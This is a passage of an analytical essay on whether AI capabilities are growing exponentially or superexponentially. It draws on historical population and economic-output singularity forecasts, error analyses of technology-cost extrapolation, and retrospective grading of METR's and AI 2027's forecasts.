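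Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made this comparison with eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It used the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and two further measures built from mathematics problems and from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, Epoch fitted every curve to the early data, recorded how well it predicted later results, then added one more observation and repeated this. The main criterion was the average error over the following six months. This is closer to real forecasting than Moss's test because the curves have to predict the results of later models.

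On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line did best, with no acceleration. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

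Epoch knew that reasoning models would matter when it chose the candidates, which gave the two lines an advantage that no forecaster in early 2024 could have had. Other accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, and Epoch says it can't determine a precise growth rate. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so the speedup may be smaller in other areas.

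The forecast date for reaching a given horizon depends heavily on whether growth sped up once or is accelerating steadily. If reasoning models caused a single change, the forecaster should extend the faster line and expect the horizon to grow exponentially. If each new training method arrives sooner than the last and adds a similar speed-up, the separate changes will together produce a superexponential curve. She can't infer from one change in 2024 how often later ones will come.

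## What became of earlier superexponential forecasts?

METR's measurements cover too few years to show how long this kind of acceleration lasts. World population and economic output have much longer records, and researchers have fitted superexponential curves to them since 1960. The best known of these curves reaches infinity in November 2026.

### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from a population with fixed birth and death rates, which grows exponentially. Biologists often adjust this model by assuming that crowding slows growth, which produces a sigmoid. The three researchers, electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, assumed the opposite for humans. People can communicate, so a larger population can cooperate more effectively against natural hazards. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population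 *N*:

$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt}=a_0N^{1/k}$$

The solution is

$$N(t)=\frac{K}{(t_0-t)^k}$$

and it becomes infinite at the date *t*₀.

A literature search yielded 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had *K* = 1.79 × 10¹¹, *k* = 0.990 and *t*₀ = 2026.87, with a stated error of ±5.5 years in the date. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

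Because *k* is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time left before *t*₀, so it takes about half as long as the previous doubling. The *AI 2027* formula gives almost the same curve if the shortening rate is 50% instead of 10%.

The fitted date does fall in the middle of November, but an error of 5.5 years makes the exact day meaningless. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) describes the choice of the 13th, von Foerster's birthday, as a joke. Von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population either. He used the equation to draw attention to the dangers of accelerating growth, according to TIME's 1960 report *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*. Von Foerster's paper called for a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady, which would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half.

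Other parts of the paper were more serious. Von Foerster and colleagues had "considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations, so people would be "squeezed to death" before they starved. They also defended the date with a kind of hindcast, claiming that, with the population data of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

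But this comparison used their own fitted date as the right answer. It showed that the date had become more stable as data accumulated, which isn't evidence that the population would follow the curve to the end. They also pointed out that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. That was true in years but not in doublings, because the curve doubles fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958 and infinitely many times in the 69 years after that.

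### Where the population curve failed

We can check the formula against the years in which the population reached each new billion. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) gives the years for three to six billion. *modeling hyperexponential growth* (2018), a set of university lecture slides, gives 2011 for seven billion, and Yakovenko gives the World Bank's figure for 2023. The formula's values are for the middle of each year, and the growth rates are averages since the year in the previous row.

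| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Actual growth per year | Formula's growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | | |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1999 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 2011 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 1.3% | 4.9% |
| 2023 | 8.1 | 53.8 | 1.2% | 13.3% |

For almost four decades, the formula's predictions stayed within about 13% of the actual population. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and the predicted doomsday, the population was still higher than the formula predicted. By 2011 the prediction was 71% too high, and by 2023 it was nearly seven times too high.

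The formula's failure was visible in the growth rates about 20 years before it was visible in the totals. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year around 1970, when the formula predicted only about 1.7%. Growth then slowed, although the formula required it to keep rising. The totals still fit well in the late 1980s because the unusually fast growth before 1970 had put the population ahead of the curve, and the curve didn't catch up until the 1990s.

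The curve failed because the feedback behind it stopped working. The economist Michael Kremer described a version of this feedback in 1993. People come up with ideas that allow the land to support more people, and in a society near subsistence the population grows until it has used up the gain. If twice as many people improve technology twice as fast, and population keeps pace with technology, then the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's equation with *k* = 1.

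A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* recalls that Kremer found the relationship fitted population estimates going back a million years but stopped working within the last couple of centuries. Above some level of income, people stop having more children as they get richer. Demographers call this change the demographic transition, and Kremer adjusted his model to allow for it. Von Foerster's equation had no term for it, and one couldn't have been derived from the 24 estimates, because world population growth was still speeding up in 1958.

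### Later singularity dates

Growth had been slowing for 30 years when two physicists, Johansen and Sornette, analysed population, world output and stock market indices together. They concluded that all three were consistent with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years.

They acknowledged that the data did little to constrain the date. With so few points and such large fluctuations, many different curves fitted almost equally well. They therefore fixed the date in advance at 2030, 2040 or 2050, and found that all three choices captured the recent acceleration, because a small change in the exponent could compensate for moving the date by a decade. When they left the date free and fitted a simple curve to population alone, they got 2078. They got 2052 by adding oscillations to the curve, which they believed were a real pattern in the data and not noise.

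Johansen and Sornette interpreted a singularity as a sign that the system was about to change abruptly, not that it would reach infinity. They saw the slowdown since 1970 as the start of that change. This makes their forecast hard to test, because they could count either continued acceleration or a slowdown as evidence for it.

Yakovenko re-examines von Foerster's hyperbola using population estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023. Von Foerster claimed that it had held for two thousand years, but Yakovenko finds that it fits only from about 1700 to 2000. Before that, the population grew almost exponentially for several thousand years, doubling roughly every 1,900 years, and then growth gradually sped up. Around 1700, annual growth roughly quadrupled, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The hyperbola fitted from 1700 still reaches infinity in 2030, close to von Foerster's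 original date.

For the period after 2000, Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with

$$N(t)=\frac{C}{\sqrt{(t_s-t)^2+\tau^2}}$$

where *t*ₛ is 2030 and τ is 32 years. Far from 2030, this is almost the same as the hyperbola. Close to 2030, the extra term keeps the denominator above zero, so the population peaks at 8.23 billion instead of becoming infinite. It then falls to 5.8 billion by 2062.

The new curve fits the slowdown, but Yakovenko knew about the slowdown when he chose the curve. The predicted peak and the steep fall after it come from the formula's symmetry around 2030, not from any observed fall in world population. The curve's maximum is easy to test because it is less than 0.2 billion above the 2023 population. At the average pace of growth since 2011, the population would pass it in about two years.

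### An economic explosion around 2047

Economic output kept accelerating for longer than population did, or at least slowed less. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) estimates that gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars.

Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated wars, plagues and booms as errors around it. Roodman built randomness into the growth process itself, so that a shock in one century changes the size of the economy and therefore its growth in later centuries. Without the random part, his equation is

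$$\frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt}=sY^B$$

where *Y* is output. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential, and if *B* is positive, output reaches infinity at a finite date. Von Foerster's equation has the same form, with *B* close to 1. For output, Roodman's estimate of *B* is about 0.55.

He then simulated thousands of possible histories. When he started them in 10,000 BC, the date of the explosion varied randomly by thousands of years. In one history, output exploded by 3000 BC, and in others it still hadn't by AD 5000. When he started from actual output in 2019, the median date of the explosion was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output would never explode was about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

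Roodman's calculation includes the randomness of history and the uncertainty in the fitted parameters, but it assumes the equation is correct. A forecaster who thought there was even a 10% chance that the equation was wrong about the future would have to put the chance of no explosion far above 1 in 10⁶⁹.

Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date and comparing its simulations with what happened next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, and the next two values, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th. The Industrial Revolution was therefore more abrupt than the model predicted. After 1990 the model erred in the other direction, with four values in a row at low percentiles. If the model were right, the percentiles should have been scattered evenly between 0 and 100, with no such runs.

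On a smooth path to a singularity in 2047, the annual growth rate is 1/(*B* × years remaining), which for 2019 gives 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%. In Roodman's data, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only 3.7% a year. Keeping his exponent but starting the curve from that slower rate moves the singularity to about 2069. The model calculates the date from the size of the economy, so it assumes that growth will quickly return to the rate the fitted curve gives for an economy of that size.

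Roodman takes the infinity in 2047 as a sign that the world economy is unstable and that very fast growth or a collapse could follow, not as a prediction he believes. When he added depletable natural resources to a related model, output took off and then crashed. His stochastic model describes ten thousand years of output well, but it overestimated growth for about three decades before he published it.

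### A few jumps instead of one curve

The same history can also look like a few periods of steady exponential growth. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides the world economy's history into hunting, farming and industry, each growing about a hundred times as fast as the one before.

In a draft from May 2000, Hanson fitted several models to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinite output in 2004. A sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%, and a version with three exponentials and adjustable transitions, which he preferred, had an average error of 1.7%. In that version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the doubling time under industry was approaching 6.3 years.

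The better fit is less impressive because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers, a size and a growth rate for each, while a hyperbola has two or three. Hanson also tried a harder test by fitting the models only to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000, and the actual growth was 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth because it placed the full arrival of industry 40 years too late.

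Both models overestimated later growth. With the values in Hanson's draft, output grows about 2.4-fold between 2000 and 2019 in the sum of exponentials and about 2.7-fold in his preferred model, whereas in Roodman's data it doubled. A model with a few jumps avoids predicting infinite output, but it didn't predict the slowdown any better.

It does not rule out an explosion either. In Hanson's preferred model, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks if the next growth mode were faster than industry by as much as earlier modes were faster than their predecessors. Its start date is much less certain. By one method it should have begun in 1976 or 1996, and by another it should begin in 2067 or 2075. Each pair of dates comes from only two past modes, far too few to show how much such dates vary.

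### Can early data separate the two?

Ben Garfinkel doubts that anyone knows enough about early growth to choose between these histories. His *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examined the evidence that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began. He concluded that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Most of the other data sets he examined did not clearly show hyperbolic growth, and he thinks a single speed-up around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well.

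Suppose there were 4.5 million people in 10,000 BC, the figure Yakovenko uses, and 600 million in 1600. Johansen and Sornette put the population two thousand years ago at about 300 million, but this number is uncertain. The table shows how much the result changes if their estimate is too high or too low by a factor of 1.5.

| Population in AD 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Doubling time, AD 1 to 1600 |
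|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 1,830 years | 1,010 years |
| 300 million | 1,650 years | 1,600 years |
| 450 million | 1,500 years | 3,860 years |

Growth speeds up under the lowest figure, stays almost constant under the middle one, and slows sharply under the highest. Von Foerster's formula implies only about 95 million people at the start of the period, a third of the later estimate. The formula closely fit the figures available in 1960, but historians have since revised some of those figures.

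Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of this in a reply to Garfinkel. He agreed that a 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for AD 1 would remove the apparent acceleration, and that real errors could easily be larger. But he argued that if the data can't distinguish the hypotheses, they should leave a forecaster near her prior. He thinks continuous acceleration deserves the higher prior because it needs fewer adjustable numbers and because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better.

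Christiano is right about the effect of bad data, but his prior is more debatable. Another commenter found the argument from fewer parameters only mildly convincing, because we know a lot about how technologies and industries grow, and many seem to grow in bursts that level off. The acceleration after 1500 doesn't settle the question either, because a single drawn-out transition would also produce it.

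Roodman makes a different objection in his reply to Garfinkel. The growth rate doesn't have to rise in exact proportion to the size of the economy to reach a singularity, because any positive *B* is enough. Evidence against *B* = 1 is therefore not evidence against superexponential growth in general. He also says that comparing the models properly requires stating how the errors behave, since an unrestricted error term can make any curve fit. He considers it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, but notes that a series of ever-faster episodes could also lead to a singularity.

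### Could AI restore the feedback?

Some people who accept that the old acceleration has ended think AI could restart it. Scott Alexander argued this in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (Slate Star Codex, 2019). In his account, a richer world before 1960 could feed more people, who produced more inventions. Since then, extra wealth has mostly made each person richer, and machines such as tractors can replace farm workers but can't invent anything. If AI could do research, extra wealth would again produce more researchers, in the form of computers.

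Roodman gives a simple example of how strong such a loop can be. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation it invests enough to add one unit to each. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output grows fourfold, to four units. If investment in each also grows fourfold, each rises from two units to six, and output grows ninefold, to 6 × 6 = 36.

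Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reaches a similar conclusion using standard growth models. For most of the last 10,000 years, labour, capital and technology could all build on one another, which explains the acceleration. The demographic transition then removed labour from this feedback loop, which explains why growth in the richest economies has been steady for about 150 years. Davidson finds that these models typically predict explosive growth, defined as more than 30% a year, if machines can substitute well enough for workers.

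Critics reply that a small change in one assumption can reverse the result. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, considers an economy whose output depends only on things it can accumulate, such as machines. If doubling them slightly less than doubles output, growth eventually slows. If doubling them slightly more than doubles output, growth accelerates toward infinite output. Full automation makes an explosion easy to derive because it removes human labour, the input that investment can't increase. How close real AI systems come to full automation is an empirical question that can't be answered with growth data from before AI.

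The same limit applies to the 2047 date from Roodman's model. If output can explode only after AI restores the feedback, then the explosion comes after AI that can do researchers' work. A curve fitted to ten thousand years of human population and output contains no information about when someone will build such AI. A forecaster can use the model to think about how fast the economy might grow after transformative AI arrives, but the 2047 date is not evidence about when it will arrive.

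### One history, fitted many times

Curves fitted to world population or output have reached infinity in 2004, 2027, 2030, 2047, 2052 and 2078. These are not six independent tests of superexponential forecasting, because they all use data from the same planet and most of those data overlap. Population and output are nearly the same series before about 1800, because most people lived close to subsistence and researchers estimate early output largely from population. The fall in birth rates also slowed the growth of both.

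The number of independent cases matters if a forecaster wants a base rate. Suppose she starts with even odds that a superexponential curve will break well before its singularity, and updates by Laplace's rule. Six independent failures would raise her probability for the next curve from 1/2 to 7/8, but one failure would raise it only to 2/3. The history of human population is much closer to one case than to six.

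Von Foerster's formula predicted world population reasonably well for one doubling after 1960, from three billion to six. The forecasts of a superhuman coder in 2025 depended on their curve holding for between ten and sixteen doublings. AI capabilities may well follow a superexponential for longer than population did, since software growth isn't limited by the time it takes to raise children, but the population record contains no example of such a long extrapolation succeeding.

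By the late 1980s, the growth rate of world population had been falling for almost two decades, while the total still matched the formula. For AI, the equivalent warning would be a doubling time that stops shrinking, or evidence that better AI systems no longer speed up research as much as the forecast assumes. Either could appear years before the measured time horizon falls clearly below the curve.

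## How large are the errors when technology trends are extrapolated?

Researchers can use technology costs to test how often trend forecasts miss and by how much, which they can't do with world population because it is close to a single case. Dozens of products have price records of ten years or more, so researchers can hide the later years, extend the trend from the earlier ones, and compare the forecast with actual prices. They call this a hindcast.

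### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran hindcasts on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer. For each year in a technology's record, they fitted six published formulas to the data before that year and forecast the cost in every later year.

Of the formulas compared, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and the general version of Moore's law was close behind. In Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aeroplane costs, cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. In Moore's law, it falls by a constant percentage each year. Their forecasts are hard to tell apart because total production of almost every technology grew roughly exponentially. When production doubles at regular intervals, a constant percentage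 fall per doubling is also a constant percentage fall per year. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so a forecaster gains little confidence from seeing them agree.

Typical errors were a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten and 2.8 after twenty, according to the average error model of Nagy and colleagues. In that model, the square root of the error, measured in powers of ten, starts at about 0.17 and grows by about 0.025 a year. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. These formulas did equally well mostly because they traced nearly the same path, so the result doesn't show that the choice between an exponential and a superexponential matters little.

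Extra flexibility made forecasts worse. A formula that combined time with total production fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. Another formula with an extra parameter was less accurate than Wright's law at long range. They attribute both failures to overfitting, meaning that the extra parameter had captured noise.

### What a short record costs

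*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives how large the errors should be. It assumes that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if the price fails to fall one year, later prices stay above the old line, and forecasts should start from the latest price. A straight line fitted through all the points, like METR's, treats such departures as temporary. For costs, forecasts from the latest price were more accurate on average than forecasts from a fitted line, especially over short periods.

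Let *K* be the standard deviation of one year's shock. Over the next *t* years the shocks add up, and their total has a variance of *K*²*t*. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only *m* past yearly changes, so her estimate has a variance of *K*²/*m*. She repeats that mistake every year, which makes it *t* times as large by the end and adds *K*²*t*²/*m* to the variance. The total is

$$K^2\left(t+\frac{t^2}{m}\right)$$

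A forecast five years ahead has an error variance of 5 + 25/5 = 10 if the slope is estimated from five past yearly steps, and 5 + 25/30 ≈ 5.8 if it is estimated from thirty, measured in units of the variance of one yearly shock. The standard errors are the square roots, about 3.2 and 2.4 times a typical yearly shock. When a forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back, half the variance comes from not knowing the slope.

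She also has to estimate *K*, and relative to her estimate the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 2 for five steps and 1.07 for thirty. This raises the figures to 20 and 6.3, so the expected squared error is more than three times as large with five steps as with thirty, even though the trend really is exponential.

The price of solar panels, for example, has fallen by about 10% a year, with a yearly shock of about 0.15 in natural logarithms. The central forecast for five years from now is 61% of today's price. A forecaster who estimated these numbers from thirty yearly steps would have a 95% range of 29% to 127%. With five steps, the range would be 16% to 226%, so she couldn't rule out a doubling of the price.

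Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on five past steps and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time roughly as predicted, but the average squared error was about twice what the formula gave, because a good year tends to follow another good year. Adding one parameter for this tendency made the predicted errors match the actual ones at nearly every forecast length. Because they chose that parameter to match the errors, the test of the model is its fit across the 20 forecast lengths, not the overall size of the errors.

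Longer records also gave better forecasts, up to 16 past steps, the most that could be tested on a reasonable number of technologies. Trends did sometimes break, but not often enough to make old data harmful. This counts against fitting only the last two years of AI progress, unless the forecaster has a specific reason to think the trend changed, such as the arrival of reasoning models. Testing more AI models from the same two years doesn't make up for a short record. In the random-walk model, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values. Extra data points from those two years reduce measurement error, but they can't show how much the pace varies over a decade.

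### Adding an unknown rate of acceleration

So far the forecaster has known that the drift is constant. Suppose instead that it changes by the same unknown amount every year, as in titotal's "quadexp" curve. She now has to estimate that amount too. Any error in it makes her drift more wrong the further she gets from her data. The middle of the forecast period is (*m* + *t*)/2 years from the middle of her record, and the resulting error in the drift builds up over *t* years. Under the same assumptions as before, the variance becomes

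$$K^2\left(t+\frac{t^2}{m}+\frac{3t^2(m+t)^2}{m(m^2-1)}\right)$$

The table gives the value in brackets for a forecast five years ahead. METR's series, which starts in 2019, has about seven yearly steps.

| Past yearly steps | Drift known to be constant | Unknown acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.0 | 72.5 |
| 7 | 8.6 | 40.7 |
| 15 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| 30 | 5.8 | 9.2 |

With thirty steps, allowing for acceleration raises the variance by more than half. With five, it multiplies the variance by seven.

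An unknown shortening rate, as in the *AI 2027* formula, widens the range even more because the acceleration compounds. Fixing the rate at 10%, as Lifland and Jurkovic did, narrows the range by assumption rather than by measurement.

Much longer records haven't removed this problem. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) studied six data series on storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of them starting in the nineteenth century. It used only record-breaking performances, so its data resemble a chart of the best AI models. In all six series, growth was significantly faster than exponential. But a curve with a finite-time singularity, a curve without one, and two exponentials joined at a break all fitted about equally well. Their extrapolations diverged widely, and the singularity dates were too uncertain to be useful.

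Those fits describe only the past, as the 2011 paper warns. Blok, who had been tracking the prices of computer components since 1993, wrote in a 2025 note added to *Trends in Computing* (2011) that the trends were already slowing dramatically by 2021. Component prices are a different measure, so this slowdown doesn't refute the 2011 paper's finding, but it is a reason for caution about extrapolating the acceleration.

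### Experts against trend models

An alternative to extrapolation is to ask people who know the technology. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' stated probabilities with forecasts from four models based on Moore's and Wright's laws, and checks both against the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019.

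The models forecast energy technology costs more accurately than the experts did. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the climate research centre CMCC, the models' 5th to 95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. The experts' ranges were too narrow, and they were again generally narrower than the models' when Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past expert forecasts, not only those about energy, often find serious overconfidence.

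Both methods were too pessimistic about progress, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is that policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector. If so, one change explains most of the misses. Even if the six technologies were independent and the forecasts unbiased, at least five forecasts would be too pessimistic 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a general bias. The comparison also covers at most ten years, and the researchers caution against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

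*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that experts surveyed in 2020 expected wind power costs in 2050 to be half what a similar survey had predicted only five years earlier, which suggests the earlier forecast was too high. Farmer and Lafond point out that forecasts of nuclear power's cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Because expert forecasts can miss in either direction, always adjusting them the same way won't correct them.

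Experts may do better if they describe a technology rather than forecast its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then use those ratings to choose a rate of cost decline from the records of similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs.

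### Calling the end too early

People who distrust exponentials can err by expecting growth to stop immediately. Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten reproduces a chart of solar forecasts from successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. The agency repeatedly expected the amount of solar power added each year to level off or even dip, but it kept growing. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* criticizes energy models in general for consistently predicting too little renewable power at too high a cost.

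Alexander's other example is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. Each new projection showed the decline slowing soon, but the actual rates kept falling at about the same pace. The decline has to end eventually, and he says it may have ended last year in South Korea, but knowing that it must end gave the UN no reason to expect the end in any particular year.

A plain exponential also forecast solar poorly. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, when it supplied about 0.2% of the world's energy. If that growth continued, solar would supply 20% by 2027. The agency's high-renewables scenario at the time had solar panels supplying only 16% of electricity by 2050. 2027 is now a few months away, and solar still supplies far less than 20% of the world's energy. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seems more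 likely than cost to depart from an exponential, and that extrapolating nuclear power's growth in 1980 would have produced a far too optimistic forecast.

Alexander chose his examples because they were failures, so they can't show how often people call the end of a trend too early. His essay also includes the airspeed record, which did level off. It had climbed through several generations of engine, each replacing one that had reached its limits, until nobody had enough reason to pay for the next. *The real cost of sequencing* similarly describes long exponential trends in computing as many S-curves laid on top of one another. To forecast a plateau, a forecaster therefore needs to show that the current method will run out and give a reason to think that no successor will arrive in time.

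### Are cost curves a fair comparison for AI?

Cost curves are a reasonable guide to how far an exponential AI trend could drift, but they probably understate the errors. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose full records showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to drop. The measured errors therefore cover only technologies that kept improving, and someone who doesn't know whether AI progress will stall should expect larger ones.

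AI is also improving faster than any technology in the set. DNA sequencing improved fastest of those, with its cost halving about every ten months, while METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months. Faster technologies had larger shocks, and for the fastest a typical yearly shock was roughly three-quarters of a year's progress. If that held for AI, a five-year forecast based on five yearly steps of data would have a standard error of about 2.4 years of progress, before allowing for acceleration or shocks that come in runs. But this estimate extends the pattern well beyond the data behind it.

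Most of the trends in these tests covered fewer doublings than the 2025 forecasts of a superhuman coder, which rely on ten to sixteen. A typical technology in the set improved by about 7% a year, so its cost halved only twice in 20 years. The cost of a transistor, however, halved about 27 times over 38 years of data, so an exponential trend can last long enough for such a forecast to come true.

The units of measurement are also a problem. A dollar per watt means much the same from one year to the next, but even in this data set, television sets improved while the researchers tracked only their cost. The problem is worse for AI scores. A percentage score on a benchmark can't pass 100, so it has to level off even if ability keeps growing. The time horizon is measured in hours and has no such ceiling, which makes it the AI measure most like a cost curve, although equal increases in it may still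 require unequal gains in ability.

The cost records are least useful for judging how much AI will speed up its own development, the question that divides AI forecasters most. Unlike beer or polyethylene, AI increasingly carries out the research that makes it cheaper. If that feedback becomes strong, progress could exceed any range a forecaster calculated from these 53 technologies, and their records contain almost no evidence about how likely that is.

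## How have AI forecasts of each kind fared since 2022?

Some forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to check. METR published a plain exponential in March 2025, and the AI Futures Project published its superexponential scenario, *AI 2027*, a month later. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's data. The oldest forecasts are probabilities that people stated in a 2022 tournament, which the organiser reviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

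| Forecast | Made | Claim | Outcome | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | March 2025 | Horizon doubles every 7 months, which gives 3.3 hours in February 2026 | About 12 hours | Too low by a factor of almost 4 |
| Superexponential | April 2025 | The events and numbers of *AI 2027* | 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025, 70% to 90% by August 2026 | Progress 10% to 35% slower than forecast |
| Sigmoid | February 2026 | Turning point in June 2025, which implies a ceiling below 5 hours | About 12 hours | Too low by a factor of more than 2 |
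| Stated probabilities | June to October 2022 | 9.7% (superforecasters) or 24.6% (experts) on average for four AI results | All four happened | Too little probability on fast progress |

### The exponential was too slow

In its original paper, METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, gives a horizon of about 3.3 hours in February 2026. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, from that month, at about 12 hours. The trend would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, so progress was about 13 months ahead of the forecast.

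Measurement error probably doesn't explain the whole gap. METR's lowest alternative estimate for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is still 1.6 times the projection.

Thomas Kwa wrote in his note for METR that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the paper came out. Doubling every seven months would have given 2.4-fold growth. He still thinks the paper did well on what mattered most, the long-run slope and the projection that horizons would reach one working month in 2030. The slope described 2019 to early 2025 fairly well, but the date now looks too late. If recent models have a horizon of about a working week and horizons double every 3.6 months, as press reports suggest, they will reach a working month in the spring of 2027.

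The forecast was too low because its doubling time was too long, not because it assumed exponential growth. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic knew that the horizon had doubled every 3.5 months since 2024. The next table starts from a 60-minute horizon in February 2025 and applies four rules that forecasters could have used that spring. The third row uses the middle values from *AI 2027*'s model, without any speed-up from AI doing research.

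| Rule | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.3 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 6.4 hours | 16 hours |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% quicker | 7.7 hours | 29 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 11 hours | 35 hours |
| Measured | about 12 hours | about 40 hours (press reports, new task suite) |

The fastest exponential came closest both times. After 18 months it was only about a quarter of a doubling above the superexponential, less than the error in a single measurement. These readings are strong evidence against the seven-month doubling time, but they can't distinguish exponential from superexponential growth.

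They also favour a short record over a long one. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite for technology costs, but the arrival of reasoning models had given forecasters a reason to suspect a break in the trend.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* includes enough numerical predictions to be graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project grades its own scenario by giving each prediction a pace, which is 100% if progress was on schedule and 50% if it was half as fast. For example, AI companies in the scenario reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April and $500 billion in October. The scenario allowed two months for this increase, but it took about six, so the pace was roughly 33%.

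| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First valuation of $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best SWE-bench score rose by 2.5 points, from 72% to 74.5%, instead of the forecast 13 points, so the miss is larger than it looks from the final score alone.

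The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. The AI Futures Project averaged first within categories and then across them, which gave 58% to 66%, or "roughly 65%". Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group considers those figures less informative because seven of the predictions concern computing power, and it is mainly uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of it. That reason is sensible, but averaging by category lowers the grade by about 10 to 20 points.

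METR's 80% time horizon grew 104% as fast as a central path from the April 2025 model, chosen from the runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. It grew only 66% as fast as the curve in the faulty graph that many readers had used.

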